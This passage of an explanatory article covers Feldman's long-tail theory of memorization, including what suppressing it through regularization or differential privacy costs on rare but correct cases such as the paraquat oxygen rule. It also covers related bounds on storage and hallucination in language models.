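# Rare but Correct Safety Cases and the Cost of Suppressing Memorization

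## Rare correct examples, training errors and memorization

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match a training set of examples, such as labelled X-rays or pages of text. Most examples follow patterns found throughout the set. A model can match the others only by storing something about each one, which researchers call memorization.

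An example that breaks the pattern may be a training error, with a wrong label or answer. It may also be a rare correct case, which is right but so unusual that the rest of the data does not predict its answer. Methods that suppress memorization affect both. Knowing how much a model loses by failing to learn the rare correct cases is important in medicine and safety work, where unusual instructions can matter a great deal.

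### Instructions that look wrong and are right

Oxygen is one of the most common treatments in emergency medicine, and doctors give as much of it as they can for carbon monoxide poisoning. But *Paraquat and Diquat*, a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's manual on pesticide poisoning, has a rule against giving supplemental oxygen to patients poisoned with paraquat, a weedkiller, until they develop severe hypoxemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood. Lung cells take up paraquat and process it in a way that produces free radicals that damage the tissue, and high concentrations of oxygen worsen this damage. Syngenta (2024), which makes paraquat, repeats the rule in its treatment booklet.

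Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can kill. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a crisis in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, the usual infusion starts at 0.1 unit per kilogram of body weight per hour, according to the 2024 consensus report *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes*. A patient in shock after an overdose of calcium channel blockers, a family of heart and blood-pressure drugs, needs far more. The American Heart Association's *Part 10* (2025), which covers resuscitation after poisoning and in other special circumstances, gives high-dose insulin its strongest class of recommendation for these patients because it strengthens the heartbeat. The Utah Poison Control Center's *High dose insulin therapy* (2021) starts with 0.5 to 1 unit per kilogram at once, then the same amount every hour, which is up to ten times the ketoacidosis rate. For a person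 of 70 kilograms, that can mean 70 units in one injection. The figure is unusual enough that *Insulin (High dose)*, a page on LITFL, a website for emergency clinicians, adds "yes, that is right" after it. Clinicians give glucose alongside the insulin to keep the patient's blood sugar up. The evidence for the treatment is weaker than the recommendation might suggest. US regulators have not approved insulin for this use, and no trial has settled the best dose, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *High dose Insulin for ccb poisoning* (2026). Calling an answer "correct" in a case like this therefore means that it matches the best current advice of specialists.

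Water puts out most fires, but on burning aluminium powder it generates hydrogen, which can explode. *Aluminum Powder, Coated*, a page in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) chemical database, reproduces the 2024 *Emergency Response Guidebook*'s instructions to use dry sand, graphite powder or a dry salt-based extinguisher, and not water, foam or carbon dioxide. NOAA's *Guide 138* (2024) also prohibits water and foam for substances that give off flammable gas when wet.

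Mistakes on these points circulate among professionals. Kreitman's *Proper Handling of Combustible Metal Fires* describes US fire commanders and crews passing on the false advice that enough water will put out a metal fire. A flow chart in the British ambulance guidelines had an empty box where the paraquat warning belonged. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE) attributed this to a typing error in its *Error notice* (2017). UF Health's *Paraquat poisoning*, a page for the public, lists oxygen among the likely hospital treatments but leaves out the restriction on its use. This is not strictly an error, since some patients do eventually need oxygen, but it reinforces the common pattern over the exception.

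An imaginary training set contains several thousand emergency records, and nearly every answer is "give oxygen". The two exceptions are the paraquat rule, which is to withhold oxygen unless the measured level is low, and a record that gives the same instruction for carbon monoxide poisoning, perhaps because a clerk copied a line into the wrong row. The carbon monoxide record is dangerously wrong because an ordinary fingertip monitor cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide from haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so it can show a normal reading while the patient's tissues lack oxygen. The set contains no other record of either poison.

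Nothing in these data shows which record is false. Suppose human biology were different, so that oxygen harmed carbon monoxide patients and helped paraquat patients. The false record would then be true and the true one false, yet the training set could be the same. Training depends only on the training set and some random numbers, so it would produce the same models in both worlds, with the same confidence in each answer. Inspecting a model could not reveal which world it came from. This argument no longer holds if the data include other evidence. For example, training text about free radicals in the lung would give a model some basis for the paraquat rule beyond the single record.

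Errors are easier to catch when there are many similar examples. Suppose someone enters an overdose rate of 1 unit of insulin per kilogram per hour in the record of a patient with ketoacidosis. If hundreds of other ketoacidosis records have 0.1, a model can use them to identify the entry as a tenfold error.

### What it means to memorize a label

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition of label memorization. A model memorizes an example's training label, the answer attached to it, when the model gives that answer only because the example was in the training data. Write A for the training procedure, S for the training set, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the input and label of example i. The letter h stands for the model that training produces. The score is then

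mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained on S without example i]

The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in a model's starting weights, so repeated runs on the same data give slightly different models. One could estimate the score for the paraquat record by training 100 models with the record and 100 without it. If 92 of the models trained with the record answer "withhold oxygen" for that patient, and 4 of those trained without it do, the score is 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score passes a fixed level, such as 0.5. The table shows the same calculation for four records, using invented figures.

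| Training record | Is it right? | Models giving this answer, trained with the record | Models giving this answer, trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis: insulin at 0.1 unit/kg/hour | Yes | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Paraquat: withhold oxygen | Yes | 92% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Carbon monoxide: withhold oxygen | No | 92% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Ketoacidosis: insulin at 1 unit/kg/hour | No | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |

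The paraquat and carbon monoxide records have the same score because it measures how much an answer depends on one example, regardless of whether the answer is true. The last row also shows that a model can memorize an error that the rest of the data contradicts, if it has the capacity to fit every example and nothing in its training discourages this.

Feldman shows that the expected average memorization score over a training set equals the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on new examples from the same source. If models typically get 98 percent of the training examples right and 75 percent of the new ones, the average score is about 0.23. Individual scores are much harder to obtain, because calculating them exactly requires retraining for every example removed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization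 and the Granular Long-Tail*, call this prohibitive for modern datasets, so researchers mostly use estimates.

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* by giving models the opening of a training passage and looking for runs of 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that matched the original. On clinical guidelines, the 30-token match rate was 1.2 percent for Llama 2, a general model, and 10.5 percent for Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text. The researchers then read 800 of Meditron's 50-token matches and found drug information in 118 and guidance on patient care in 39, which they regard as beneficial recall. Another 192 were copies of one website's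 disclaimer.

That disclaimer has a high rate of verbatim memorization but would have almost no label memorization, because the training text held so many copies that removing any one would change nothing. Conversely, a model might give the paraquat answer in words that appear nowhere in its training text and still depend on a single record for it.

A model can also answer an odd case correctly without memorizing it. It might infer the paraquat rule from general material on free radicals and oxygen. It would then answer correctly with or without the record, so both probabilities in the formula would be high and the score would be close to zero. The score would also be close to zero if the model failed to learn the case at all, because both probabilities would be low. Distinguishing these two situations requires the accuracy as well as the score.

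### The long tail and its hard examples

Storing one patient's record can help a model with other patients because cases come in subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs that share an answer. Paraquat patients of different ages might form one subpopulation. Feldman's example is photographs of birds, which divide by species and also by viewpoint and setting, such as birds in foliage or against the sky. The groups depend on the features a model picks up, so they need not match any category a person would name.

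In many kinds of data, a few subpopulations are very common and many are rare. The rare ones form the long tail. Each is a small part of the data, but together they make up a large share. A standard mathematical example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items, the most common accounts for about 9 percent of the data. The 49,000 items outside the top thousand together account for about a third, though each makes up less than one example in 11,000.

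A training set drawn from such data will contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Feldman calculates that about 17 percent of the examples in a sample of 50,000 from this distribution would be singletons. Some of the distribution's 50,000 items would not appear in the sample.

Whether a hard example is worth learning depends on where it comes from. An atypical but useful example might belong to a subpopulation that makes up about one case in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 records will contain about one member of that subpopulation, and new members will keep appearing at the same rate, so learning the example can correct roughly one future answer in 10,000. These small gains add up across the thousands of such subpopulations in a long tail.

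An outlier comes from a much rarer kind of case, say one in ten million, that happened to appear in the sample. Learning it improves one answer in ten million, so it barely changes average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, whether it misnames a bird or leads to a patient's death, so an example that is nearly useless for accuracy may still matter for safety.

How a model should treat a mislabelled example depends on whether the training data also contains similar examples with correct labels. In the ketoacidosis case, the other records give the right dose, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. For a mislabelled singleton, there are no similar examples to learn the right answer from. Feldman argues that fitting its label is still the better choice, provided that the recorded label is more likely to be right than any alternative.

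A useful singleton and an outlier look the same in the data because each appears exactly once. Feldman uses this to prove that near-optimal accuracy on long-tailed data requires memorizing some examples that turn out to be useless. In their survey, Li and colleagues criticize much memorization research for treating atypical and noisy examples as one category. They also distinguish both from class imbalance, in which an entire class, such as one disease, has few examples.

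### Why developers suppress memorization

The best-documented reason is privacy. In a membership inference attack, an outsider queries a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data, which can itself be revealing if the data came from, say, a cancer clinic. A language model may also reproduce the record itself. Li and colleagues trained diagnostic models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information from those records. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found potentially sensitive details outside the standard definition of protected health information, such as family relationships, in 98 of them.

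A model that reproduces long passages of a book or article may also infringe its copyright. Developers know that their data contain mistakes. A model that fits every record will fit the false carbon monoxide record too, and may repeat it to someone who acts on it.

Regularization is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting individual examples. For instance, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the oddest examples. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole components, and the share removed is the network's sparsity. Developers prune mainly to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, so any loss of memorized examples is usually a side effect.

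Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much adding or removing one training record can change the distribution of trained models. In its usual form, the probability of any outcome with the record is at most e^epsilon times the probability without it, plus delta. Developers commonly obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's effect and adds random noise. The guarantee therefore limits how much a model can learn from a singleton. Without the paraquat record, 4 percent of models in the table gave the right answer. With epsilon at 1 and delta negligible, adding the record can raise that to at most about 11 percent, compared with 92 percent under ordinary training. The same bound applies to the false carbon monoxide record.

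## Feldman's theory: what it costs not to learn examples seen once

A model that does not memorize will get some singletons wrong. In his long-tail theory, presented at the theoretical computer science conference STOC in 2020, Feldman showed that each of these mistakes raises the error on new inputs by the expected frequency of the singleton's subpopulation. Each increase is tiny, but on long-tailed data the total can reach several percentage points.

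### The model

The theory starts with a simplified world of N points, each standing for a whole subpopulation. For example, all paraquat patients would be one point and all ketoacidosis patients another. Every point has a correct label and a frequency, the chance that a new input comes from it. A learner, meaning any training procedure, receives n random examples and must then label new inputs from the same source.

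The learner has no advance information about how common any particular point is. Feldman models this with a list of N possible frequencies, which he calls the prior. He assigns each point a random value from the list, then rescales the values so that they add up to 1. The learner may have access to the list, which shows that a few subpopulations are common and most are rare, but not which are which.

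The correct labels are random too. Some may be easy to guess. For example, if most poisons call for oxygen, "give oxygen" is a good guess for a poison absent from the training data. The theory matters most when labels are hard to guess from other subpopulations, either because no pattern connects them or because finding the pattern would take too much computation. For the numerical examples, Feldman assumes the extreme case, where all labels are equally likely and knowing one reveals nothing about the others.

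Feldman compares each learner with the best any learner could do with the same n examples. Even the best learner makes mistakes, because some subpopulations will be missing from the training set and the learner has to guess their labels. If the training labels are all correct, the best strategy is to give the recorded label for every point that appeared and the most likely label for every point that did not.

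### The cost of missing one singleton

Suppose a training method gives up on some singletons, so that the finished model gets them wrong. Feldman's main result, Theorem 2.3, is that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training set. The full theorem has matching terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on. It holds for each possible training set as well as on average.

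The proof divides a model's error into two parts. On points that never appeared in training, the best any learner can do is guess the most likely label. On points that did appear, the training set supplies the correct label, so a wrong answer adds avoidable error equal to the point's frequency. The learner does not know this frequency, but Bayes' rule gives its expected value. That value depends only on how many times the point appeared, because Feldman draws the labels independently of the frequencies.

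If a subpopulation has frequency α, its chance of appearing exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, because one example must come from it and the other n − 1 must come from elsewhere. Taking the average of α, with each possible value weighted by this chance, gives

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the frequencies a subpopulation might have.

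In one of the paper's examples, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half comes from outliers with frequency 1/n². If n is 10,000, there are 5,000 subpopulations, each making up one case in 10,000, and 50 million outliers, each making up one case in 100 million. By the formula, a typical training set would contain about 1,840 singletons from the more common subpopulations and about 5,000 from the outliers. Any given singleton has about a 27 percent chance of coming from one of the more common subpopulations, so τ₁ is about 0.27/n, or one in 37,000.

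A learner that had the true frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no increase in error. Without those frequencies, it has to treat all 6,840 singletons alike, and a model that gets 5,000 of them wrong has an expected error more than 13 percentage points above the best achievable.

Older analyses of generalization lead to the opposite advice. They set upper limits on a model's error without using any information about how frequencies are likely to be distributed, so the limits must hold even if every singleton is an outlier and learning singletons gains nothing. Feldman points out that a developer who used these limits to decide how many labels to memorize would fit no singletons.

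### A long-tailed example

For the Zipf distribution with N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or one in 106,000. This is less than half of 1/n, the observed frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in n draws, because so many subpopulations have true frequencies below 1/n, some as low as 0.09/n.

About 17 percent of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. If a model got every one of them wrong, its error would rise by 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8 percentage points. But a model that learned nothing from the singletons would still guess right a tenth of the time with ten classes and half the time with two, which reduces the excess error to about 7 and 4 points, respectively. The best achievable errors are about 15 percent with ten classes and 8.5 percent with two, so ignoring the singletons raises total error to roughly 22 percent and 12.5 percent.

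The best learner's errors all come from subpopulations that are missing from the training set. These also make up about 17 percent of the data, because in a large random sample the share of singletons is a good estimate of the total frequency of everything the sample missed. A data source with many singletons will therefore keep producing new kinds of case, which memorization cannot help with.

### When the recorded label may be wrong

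Real training sets contain errors, and Theorem 2.4 extends the result to them. The cost of not fitting a singleton now depends on a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the likeliest alternative. If the alternative is more likely, the margin is zero. The bound becomes

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected sum, over singletons, of margin × probability that the model does not give the recorded label)

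The paper's printed definition of the margin mistakenly takes the minimum of zero and the difference between the two probabilities, when the proof requires the maximum. The minimum can never be positive, so it would make the theorem empty.

Suppose there are ten classes and a careless process has replaced 20 percent of the labels with random ones. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so 82 percent of the recorded labels are correct, and each of the nine alternatives has a 2 percent chance of being the true one. The margin is 0.8, so each singleton the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.8 × τ₁ to its expected error. In the Zipf example, about 1,500 of the 8,500 singletons would have wrong labels, and the learner with the lowest expected error would reproduce all of them because it cannot tell which they are. Fitting them adds little error, because without the recorded label the learner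 would have been guessing among ten labels anyway.

The recorded label must be the most likely one, and this condition is harder to meet when the record contradicts a strong general rule. Suppose that one poison in 200 really does require withholding oxygen, and that clerks enter this instruction by mistake in one record in 1,000. A lone "withhold oxygen" record is then right about 83 percent of the time, and a model should learn it. If only one poison in 10,000 is a true exception, the same record is right about 9 percent of the time. The model with the lowest expected error would not learn it, and would give the wrong answer for the few poisons that are true exceptions. With two possible answers, the theorem supports learning odd records only where true exceptions outnumber the mistakes that look like them. Feldman thinks that most standard benchmark datasets meet the condition because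 few of their labels are wrong, but this may not be true of medical notes or text from the web.

### From single points to real inputs

In the simplified model the same point can appear many times, but real inputs almost never repeat exactly. Two paraquat patients will differ in age, blood tests and the wording of their notes. A developer could change a trained model's answers on the exact records in its training set without affecting its error on new patients. Fitting a record is therefore useful only if it also changes how the model handles similar cases.

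Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it with a number, λ₁, between 0 and 1. The probability that a model gives any answer, or set of answers, may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ between a singleton and a random new member of the same subpopulation. If λ₁ is 1, learning the training case means learning the whole subpopulation. Suppose 92 percent of models answer "withhold oxygen" for the paraquat patient in the training set, but only 70 percent do so for new paraquat patients. The gap is 0.22, so λ₁ can be at most 0.78. Theorem 3.2 is the same as Theorem 2.3 except that missing a singleton adds λ₁ × τ₁ to the error.

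Strong coupling is easy to show for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything else, λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers, provided that members of the same subpopulation point in similar directions and different subpopulations are almost at right angles. In the paper's illustration, the number of input dimensions that guarantees this grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, which would be billions for 50,000 examples. There is no proof for deep neural networks, but Feldman expects them to show coupling because their last layers behave somewhat like both simpler methods. Feldman and Zhang (2020) later tested the theory on trained image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

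The extended theory also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that all members of a subpopulation share a label. Paraquat patients with severe hypoxemia, who do need oxygen, would therefore have to be a separate subpopulation. Feldman shows that the result still holds with slight overlap.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) argue in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that Feldman's theory about labels applies to language models, because a language model is a classifier whose label is the next token. Internally, the model represents passages with similar meanings as nearby points, which usually have the same continuation. The passages therefore form clusters, many of them rare, which play the role of subpopulations in the theory. The paper's theorems are about simple mathematical clusters, so applying the theory to language models is a plausible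 analogy that still needs evidence from trained models.

The theory may also leave out a benefit of memorization. It places every input in one subpopulation, so it does not separately count how much a memorized example helps with inputs that combine several rare features. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study this benefit in a linear model with more features than training examples. They prove that the model can learn many features from a single appearance of each and then predict well when those features occur together, even if the combination never appeared in training.

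Zhou and colleagues then trained small neural networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets. Each kind of Omniglot character appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and memorized the training data could handle new inputs containing two Omniglot characters. Networks with strong weight decay, which kept them from memorizing, did significantly worse. Networks that processed all three images as a single input also did significantly worse. This suggests that memorizing rare pieces helps only if the model can also recombine them.

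### The effect of a cap on memorization

Under Theorem 2.3, getting singletons wrong raises a model's generalization error, but a model can get a singleton right without memorizing it. The probability that a model gets a training example wrong equals the probability that it would have been wrong without training on that example, minus the example's memorization score. The invented paraquat record has a score of 0.88. Of the models trained without it, 96 percent were wrong, so 8 percent of those trained with it were wrong (0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08). If the training method had capped the score at 0.5, at least 46 percent of the models trained with the record would have been wrong.

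Corollary 4.6 applies this to any learner whose memorization scores never exceed a cap, γ (gamma). With correct training labels, the bound is

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected sum, over singletons, of 1 − q − γ)

where q is the probability of the label that the rest of the training data makes likeliest. With ten equally likely labels and a cap of 0.5, each singleton adds at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 times τ₁. Feldman presents regularization and compression as ways of imposing such a cap, while admitting that this is "somewhat simplistic", and proves a similar bound for differentially private learners. Nobody can read γ off a weight-decay setting, however, so applying the corollary to a real training run would require measuring how much the model memorizes.

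A cap on memorization can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Feldman's example uses ten equally likely labels, a cap of 0.5 and Zipf frequencies within each group.

| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Best achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small group | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
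| Large but more varied group | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A hospital might train one model on 50,000 adult records and 10,000 children's records, with equally varied cases in each group. The cap would add 1.5 points to the error for adults and 3.5 points for children, even though the same rule applies to every record. Overall error would rise by only about 1.8 points because most of the patients are adults. The relative increase would be larger for adults, whose error would almost double while children's would rise by about a third. But the cap would cause more than twice as many additional mistakes per child as per adult.

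Group size is only part of the explanation. The more varied group in the table has as many training examples as the large group but loses about twice as much accuracy, because its examples are spread over five times as many subpopulations. Feldman suggests that developers could even out these losses by regularizing some groups less than others. They could also give some groups weaker privacy protection, if the gain in accuracy justified the added risk.

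The corollary gives a much weaker bound for rare exceptions to a strong rule. If 99.5 percent of poisons call for oxygen, q is 0.995, and 1 − q − γ is negative for any cap above 0.005. The bound is then uninformative, because a model that always answers "give oxygen" is wrong on very few singletons. Under Theorem 2.3, each exception the model misses still adds τ₁ to the expected error, but there are too few exceptions to affect the average much.

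### When ignoring singletons is cheap

Singletons are worth learning when the data contains subpopulations with frequencies close to 1/n. Without such subpopulations, a model can ignore singletons and lose almost no accuracy, even if the training set is full of them. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data that comes from subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. This bound is loose; in the Zipf example, it gives about 0.03/n, but the true value is 0.47/n.

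Lemma 2.7 covers the opposite case, in which subpopulation frequencies have a wide gap around 1/n. If every subpopulation's frequency is either much higher than 1/n or at most some tiny value θ, then τ₁ is at most 2θ. Suppose n is 10,000 and half of the data comes from outliers, each making up no more than one case in 200 million. Every other subpopulation makes up at least one case in 450, so it will almost certainly appear several times. About 5,000 of the training examples will be singletons, nearly all of them outliers. Ignoring all the singletons raises the error by at most 0.005 percentage points, or one answer in 20,000.

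The two-frequency example also had about 5,000 outliers in its training set. With two equally likely labels, ignoring every singleton in that example would raise the error rate by about 9 percentage points. The difference comes entirely from the 5,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n. The number of singletons in a training set is therefore not enough to estimate the effect of ignoring them.

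Koopman (2018) made a similar point about testing self-driving vehicles in a talk at a NASA workshop. In the example, a vehicle meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only 1 percent of them. Fixing all of those improves the vehicle from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. The surprises are collectively as dangerous in the second case as in the first, but learning from the ones that occurred barely helps, because the next one will almost always be of a new kind.

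Whether a case counts as an outlier also depends on the size of the training set. A condition that affects one patient in 10 million is an outlier in a set of 10,000 records. In a set of 10 million, its frequency is 1/n, and learning it from one example can improve average performance. Adding data therefore makes some outliers worth learning, but it also brings in new, rarer outliers.

### Average error and harm

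Theorem 2.3 is about average error, so it does not show that any single, extremely rare case is worth learning, however dangerous a mistake on that case may be.

The proof still works if mistakes do different amounts of harm in different subpopulations, as long as these amounts are known and independent of the frequencies. The expected harm of missing a singleton is then τ₁ times the harm of a mistake on its subpopulation. Suppose a case makes up one input in 10 million and a mistake on it is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Getting it wrong would do as much expected harm as ordinary mistakes on one input in 1,000. Someone has to supply these harm values, because the training data does not contain them.

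The rarest cases can have very little effect on an average, as figures on rare diseases show. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* covers 3,728 diseases listed in Orphanet, a database of rare conditions. Of these, 3,135 affect no more than one person in a million and together account for an estimated 11,743 of the country's 3 million rare-disease patients, or about 0.4 percent. A diagnostic model that failed on all 3,135 could still be right for more than 99 percent of rare-disease patients. The estimates are rough because most of the diseases have only counts of reported cases or families. But *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), an earlier worldwide analysis of the same database, found a similar concentration, with 149 diseases accounting for about 80 percent of the total burden.

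Averages can hide failures on larger groups too. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that systems with high overall accuracy often do much worse on particular subsets of images, especially uncommon ones, with differences that can exceed 20 percent. Pathologists call this hidden stratification, and the paper recommends testing each relevant subset separately. Testers can do this only for subsets they can name and find enough examples of, which rules out most singletons.

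Some medical benchmarks now grade mistakes by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on requests for clinical advice and found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) had a panel of language models rate one system's answers to questions from two medical benchmarks. The panel flagged 13.4 percent as critically harmful on one benchmark and 2.9 percent on the other. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and the panel's members differed widely in how severely they judged, so the result is limited evidence of how closely harm follows accuracy. Neither paper traces severe errors back to rare training examples, which would be necessary to estimate the harm from suppressing memorization.

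Considering harm can also be a reason not to learn an odd record. If the aim is to minimize average error, a lone "withhold oxygen" entry that is 83 percent likely to be right is worth learning. But learning it may not be worth the risk if wrongly withholding oxygen would do far more damage than wrongly giving it.

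## Further theory: when memorization is required and when it is not

Under Feldman's theorem, a model needs the right answer for the lone paraquat record and enough detail to recognize the next paraquat patient. That detail may be most of the record, because one example is not enough to tell which features define the group.

### Storing irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that high accuracy requires memorization in two artificial tasks. They measure memorization as the number of bits the trained model reveals about the training examples to an observer who knows everything about the data source but has not seen the training set. This counts only information specific to the sample. A sample of n examples with d yes-or-no features each contains at most about nd bits. In both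 tasks, any learner with close to the lowest achievable error must store a constant fraction of those bits.

In the cluster task, each cluster has a small hidden set of features whose values are the same for all its members. Every other feature takes one of two values with equal probability. The learner sees labelled examples and must assign new ones to the right cluster.

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters with one training example each, and that 600 of the 10,000 features are fixed in each cluster. The fixed values are random too, so the model can't tell from one example which features are fixed. It can, however, compare a new input with every stored example. Two members of the same cluster agree on about 5,300 features, which are the 600 fixed ones and about half of the other 9,400. Members of different clusters agree on about 5,000, give or take 50, so the right cluster is obvious. If the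 model had kept only 1,000 features per example, members of the same cluster would agree on about 530 and members of different clusters on about 500, give or take 16. About 30 wrong clusters would then match as well as the right one by chance. The model therefore needs to store a large share of each example's features, although 94 percent of them have nothing to do with the cluster. Brown and colleagues set the number of fixed features close to the minimum that makes the task solvable, and their proof covers every method of compression.

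In the next-symbol task, each subpopulation has a hidden string of random bits. An example shows the start of the string, cut off at a random point and sometimes with errors, and the learner must predict the next bit. A future example could stop anywhere, so the model may need any of the bits. To get close to the best possible accuracy, a learner must store nearly all the information in a constant fraction of its examples.

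These theorems do not show that anyone could extract the stored details. Brown and colleagues tested extraction separately by training simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial cluster data. Attackers who could only query the models recovered over 97 percent of the singletons' bits on average.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images. They believe weaker results would hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which, but they have not proved this.

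This assumption does not hold for medical records. After training on thousands of poisoning cases, a model has evidence that the name of the poison matters more than the date of admission, so it could discard most of the paraquat record and keep the poison's name and the instruction. The theorems are therefore better evidence against methods that stop a model from learning a rare answer than against methods that only stop it from reproducing the record.

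### Facts that appear once in a language model's training text

A language model can also state things that were never in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate for such inventions, or hallucinations, from the share of facts that appear exactly once. With at least 99 percent probability over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of possible false ones) − 7/√n

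where n is the number of training documents. Their facts are arbitrary ones, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule predicts. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text.

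The share of facts seen once, like the share of singletons, indicates how much is missing from the training text. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they have in reality. It cannot distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

The hallucinations in this bound are therefore about facts the model never saw. A model could memorize every fact that appeared once and still hallucinate at the same rate, so the bound does not show that memorization prevents hallucination. A model that also failed to learn the facts it saw would make more mistakes.

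*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Suppose a model trains on 100 million answers about birthdays, 20 percent of them about people who appear only once, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. By the theorem, a perfectly calibrated model will then err at least 18 percent of the time, and the paper describes an algorithm with an error rate of about 20 percent. The bound subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, so it is useful only for questions with many possible answers. A choice between giving and withholding oxygen has only one wrong answer, which puts the bound below zero. The bound could apply to an arbitrary drug dose, which has many possible wrong values. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that the bound does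 not work as a formula for predicting actual error rates, because the weight of each term varied widely with the model and the data.

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. Both are badly calibrated as models of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained to match a body of text and have had no further training. But Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that produces statements from outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

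Kalai and colleagues propose tests that reward abstaining. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering from a record that is 83 percent likely to be right would then score −0.7 on average, so the model should abstain, whereas at a threshold of 0.5 it should answer.

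Abstaining works for birthdays because a model can be uncertain about a person it has never read about. It works less well for rare exceptions to a strong rule. If oxygen is the right treatment for 99.5 percent of poisons, a calibrated model that has not learned the paraquat exception may be 99.5 percent confident in the wrong answer, and so would not abstain even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. Even if it did abstain, it would not tell the clinician about the exception, although "I don't know" is safer than "give oxygen" if it prompts a call to a poison centre.

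Limited storage can cause a model to make false statements even when every fact was in its training data. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that must separate random true statements from a much larger number of false ones. If the model's confidence scores carry b bits of information per fact and it accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. With 5 bits per fact, that is one in 32. Compression and differential privacy both limit how much a model can store, so this result is more directly relevant to them than the bounds based on facts seen once.

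### Where the extra errors fall

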